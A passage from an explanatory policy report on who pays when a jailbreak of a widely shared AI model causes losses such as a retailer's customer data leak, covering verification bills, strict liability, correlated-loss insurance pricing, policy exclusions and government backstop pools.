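| California | Bill SB 813 | Certified systems would gain protection from liability |

None of these measures makes a provider pay for the retailer's leak, and the Ohio bill could make it harder to claim against the provider. If the provider's model had passed verification for this kind of risk, customers would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation to the verifier or concealed risks. That could be fair if verification were demanding. But if verifiers missed the jailbreak, customers whose data leaked would lose most of their chance of compensation from the provider.

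The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that providers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Allen replies that the state would license verifiers and that the Ohio and Connecticut measures forbid verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These protections are useful, but verifiers would still want to be hired again. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, also funded Allen's paper.

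Congress may settle some of this. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would require the largest developers to use licensed verifiers every six months. It would also override state laws that specifically regulate model development for three years.

### Making the provider pay without fault

The boldest alternative is to make providers liable for harm even when they were careful. Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The law already makes people who do either pay for the damage, because some danger remains however careful they are. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that AI companies create risks for other people.

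This would solve much of the incentive problem described at the start of this section. In that example, each new customer would add $12,000 a year to the popular provider's expected bill and $11,000 to its rival's. The model's price would then include the cost that the newcomer ignored. A provider would also know that one jailbreak could lead to a thousand claims, and could spend accordingly.

A company that can pay at most $20 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster causes $20 billion or $100 billion in damage. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting some of the shortfall early, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster. The $80 billion the company could not pay amounts to an expected $8 million a year.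 If the same practice causes a smaller accident about once in ten years, adding $80 million to the damages for each accident would cover that amount on average.

A leak of shopping records is probably too weak as evidence of catastrophic risk to justify such damages. A jailbreak that produced real help with a weapon would be a stronger case for them. In either case, plaintiffs under strict liability would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove causation, so the law would have to state whether a criminal's act excuses the provider.

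Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, offers a qualified defence of negligence as the general rule for developing and releasing foundation models. An advantage of negligence is that it treats a provider that fixes a jailbreak in two days differently from one that ignores it for a year, while strict liability distinguishes between them only through the amount of harm that follows. Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung have also argued that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators write proper rules.

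Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could, through its effect on insurance, hurt the people it is meant to protect. For example, if providers can't insure the new liability, some might withdraw useful products and others might go bankrupt after the first large event. This is perhaps the most serious objection to strict liability for losses that share a cause, since the claims arrive together.

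Product makers might also become careless if the provider paid for everything. The retailer could save $20,000 by leaving every customer's records open. A law could avoid this by reducing the provider's share of the loss when the product maker gave the model powers it didn't need or turned off a safeguard.

Open-weight models are harder to fit into the scheme. Their developers can't see how people use the models or recall faulty copies, and may earn nothing from companies that download them. Unlimited liability could stop developers from releasing many models, including some that companies need as backups. But a complete exemption would reward product makers for switching to models whose developers nobody can sue.

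Europe's new directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. It isn't clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

A product maker that substantially modifies a model, for example by training away its refusals, can also become liable as a manufacturer. It avoids this liability if it proves that the damage came from a part it didn't change. This may be very hard to prove, because adapted models often inherit jailbreaks from the original and also lose some refusals. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) examines how the AI Act and related laws should divide duties when companies modify general-purpose models. A rule that treated every small adaptation as a substantial modification would discourage product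 makers from adding their own safeguards.

### Why insurers fear a shared model

Liability determines who must pay for a loss, but whether they can pay often depends on insurance. An insurer can promise each client far more than the client pays in premiums because only a few clients normally claim in the same year. The insurer can't rely on this if one jailbreak works against all of its clients, because they could all claim at once.

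In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguished between correlated failures within a firm and across firms. A firm whose computers all tend to fail together faces a rare but very large loss, which makes insurance attractive. If computers at many firms fail together, the insurer needs much more money in reserve and has to charge more. Insurance is therefore better suited to damage by a dishonest employee, which can affect many systems in one firm but seldom reaches another, than to worms, which spread through many firms at once.

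A shared AI model can produce both correlations. Suppose a retailer has ten agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $200,000 loss. Its expected loss is $20,000 a year whether or not the agents fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of losing $2 million in one year is practically zero. If they all use one model and fail together, the chance is 1%, and the retailer will want insurance.

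Now suppose an insurer covers 1,000 of these retailers and wants enough money to pay every claim in at least 199 years out of 200. Investors want 8% a year on any money it holds beyond the expected claims of $20 million. Ignoring other costs, the premiums would be:

| How the retailers fail | Money the insurer needs | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $38 million | $21,400 |
| In ten independent groups of 100, one for each model | $200 million | $34,400 |
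| All together, on one model | $2 billion | $178,400 |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the last premium is more than eight times the first. Few retailers would pay $178,400 to insure against an expected loss of $20,000, so the market could disappear even though everyone agreed about the risk.

Even with ten models, the insurer needs $2 billion if the annual chance of a jailbreak that works on all of them exceeds 0.5%. The insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen similarly warn in their research that losses can spread even when clients use different providers, as reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026).

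Insurers appear to think about the risk this way. According to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter essay, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once. He describes a provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Most published scenarios likewise give a mechanism and a number of victims but little basis for estimating a probability. Past AI losses are also little help in estimating the size of a loss. Allen's examples range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

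### Exclusions and the new policies

Many insurers have responded by excluding AI from ordinary business policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability insurance became available to American insurers in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year and that state commissioners approved over 80% of such requests. AIG obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no plans to use it, so filings overstate how much coverage insurers have already removed.

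W. R. Berkley has proposed an exclusion for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it would let an insurer refuse to pay because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has a financial interest, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern seems justified.

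The retailer might still have a good claim under a separate cyber policy, which often covers privacy breaches that involve AI. The dispute would probably be over wording. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy may cover "unauthorized access to a Computer System", and it isn't clear that manipulating a model counts. Someone who jailbreaks a shopping agent may have logged in as an ordinary customer, so the access itself may have been authorized.

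Insurers call cover for a risk "silent" when the policy neither includes nor excludes that risk. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is under silent policies. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. Even if the true share is much lower, a jailbreak of a widely shared model could produce thousands of claims on policies that were not priced for it.

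Policies written for AI are becoming more common. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million, if the client passes regular tests. Either would easily cover one retailer's $2 million loss. But some policies exclude typical product makers, which use another company's AI service. AXA XL's generative AI cover, for example, is only for companies that develop or run their own models.

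Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions and found no public product that covers a failure spreading across many insurers' clients. They relied on insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts, so they probably overestimate how much cover exists, which makes the gap they found more convincing. Chubb, a large insurer, may explicitly exclude such failures. AgentInsured's *Future Proof The Authority Stack* reports that Chubb covers some isolated AI incidents but excludes events that affect many clients at once, though this is an unsigned web page and so a weak source.

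Supporters of insurance hope it will improve safeguards, because an insurer can demand tests and charge careless companies more. The history of cyber insurance is discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose research Allen discusses, found that insurers competed on price and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Early cyber insurers also lacked reliable records of past losses. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), AI insurers are likely to have this problem for longer because the technology changes so fast. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic. They expect a dedicated AI market to develop as the cyber market did, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

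### Who could cover the worst year

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers feared too many losses at once. The United States did so for nuclear accidents in 1957 and terrorism in 2002, and Britain for terrorism in 1993. In each case, private insurers sold cover once a government or a shared pool took on the largest losses.

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC and co-authors from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that AI cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. Its plan follows the nuclear model. By Allen's account, private cover would pay roughly the first $500 million of a disaster, an industry-funded pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only for losses above that.

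If the leaks at 1,000 retailers qualified, private cover would pay $500 million, the pool would pay $1.5 billion, and taxpayers would pay nothing. Because rival providers would contribute to the pool, each would have a financial reason to warn the others about a jailbreak. But careful providers would also help pay for losses caused by careless ones, unless contributions reflected the quality of each provider's safeguards.

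The plan works only if it covers the policies that would pay for the retailers' losses. The nuclear scheme insures the operator's liability, but under most of the rules above, the provider would owe the retailers little or nothing. A fund that covered only providers' liability would therefore pay out little, even if retailers went bankrupt. Covering the retailers' own insurers, as the American terrorism scheme does for property insurers, would avoid this problem, but it would also weaken the provider's incentive to prevent jailbreaks unless the fund could recover money from the provider afterwards.

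A fund also needs a precise definition of the event it covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. If different criminals used the same jailbreak at different retailers over six months, there could be a similar dispute over whether to count it as one event or many.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for AI providers to be required to carry insurance, as nuclear plant operators are. Weil's proposal, as described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), would require more cover as models gain dangerous capabilities. For theft from products, the requirement should also depend on how many products use the model and what those products can do. A less capable model that issues refunds for 10,000 shops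 could cause more insured losses than a highly capable one with few customers.

An insurer could also charge product makers more for using a model that many of its other clients use. The newcomer would then pay some of the cost that it had ignored. In the table of premiums, moving from one model to ten independent ones saves each retailer $144,000 a year, and the insurer could give part of that saving to those who move first. It would have to consider the quality of each model's safeguards, or it would reward clients for moving to models that attackers can break easily.

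Competition limits what such premiums can achieve. An insurer cares about the mix of models among its own clients, which may differ from the mix in the whole market. If ten insurers each specialised in a different kind of shop and had their clients spread evenly over the same three models, each would look well diversified. One jailbreak could still hit a third of the clients of all ten. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, are better placed to notice this because they cover many portfolios. But they would need every policyholder to disclose which model its product uses, and many don't know.
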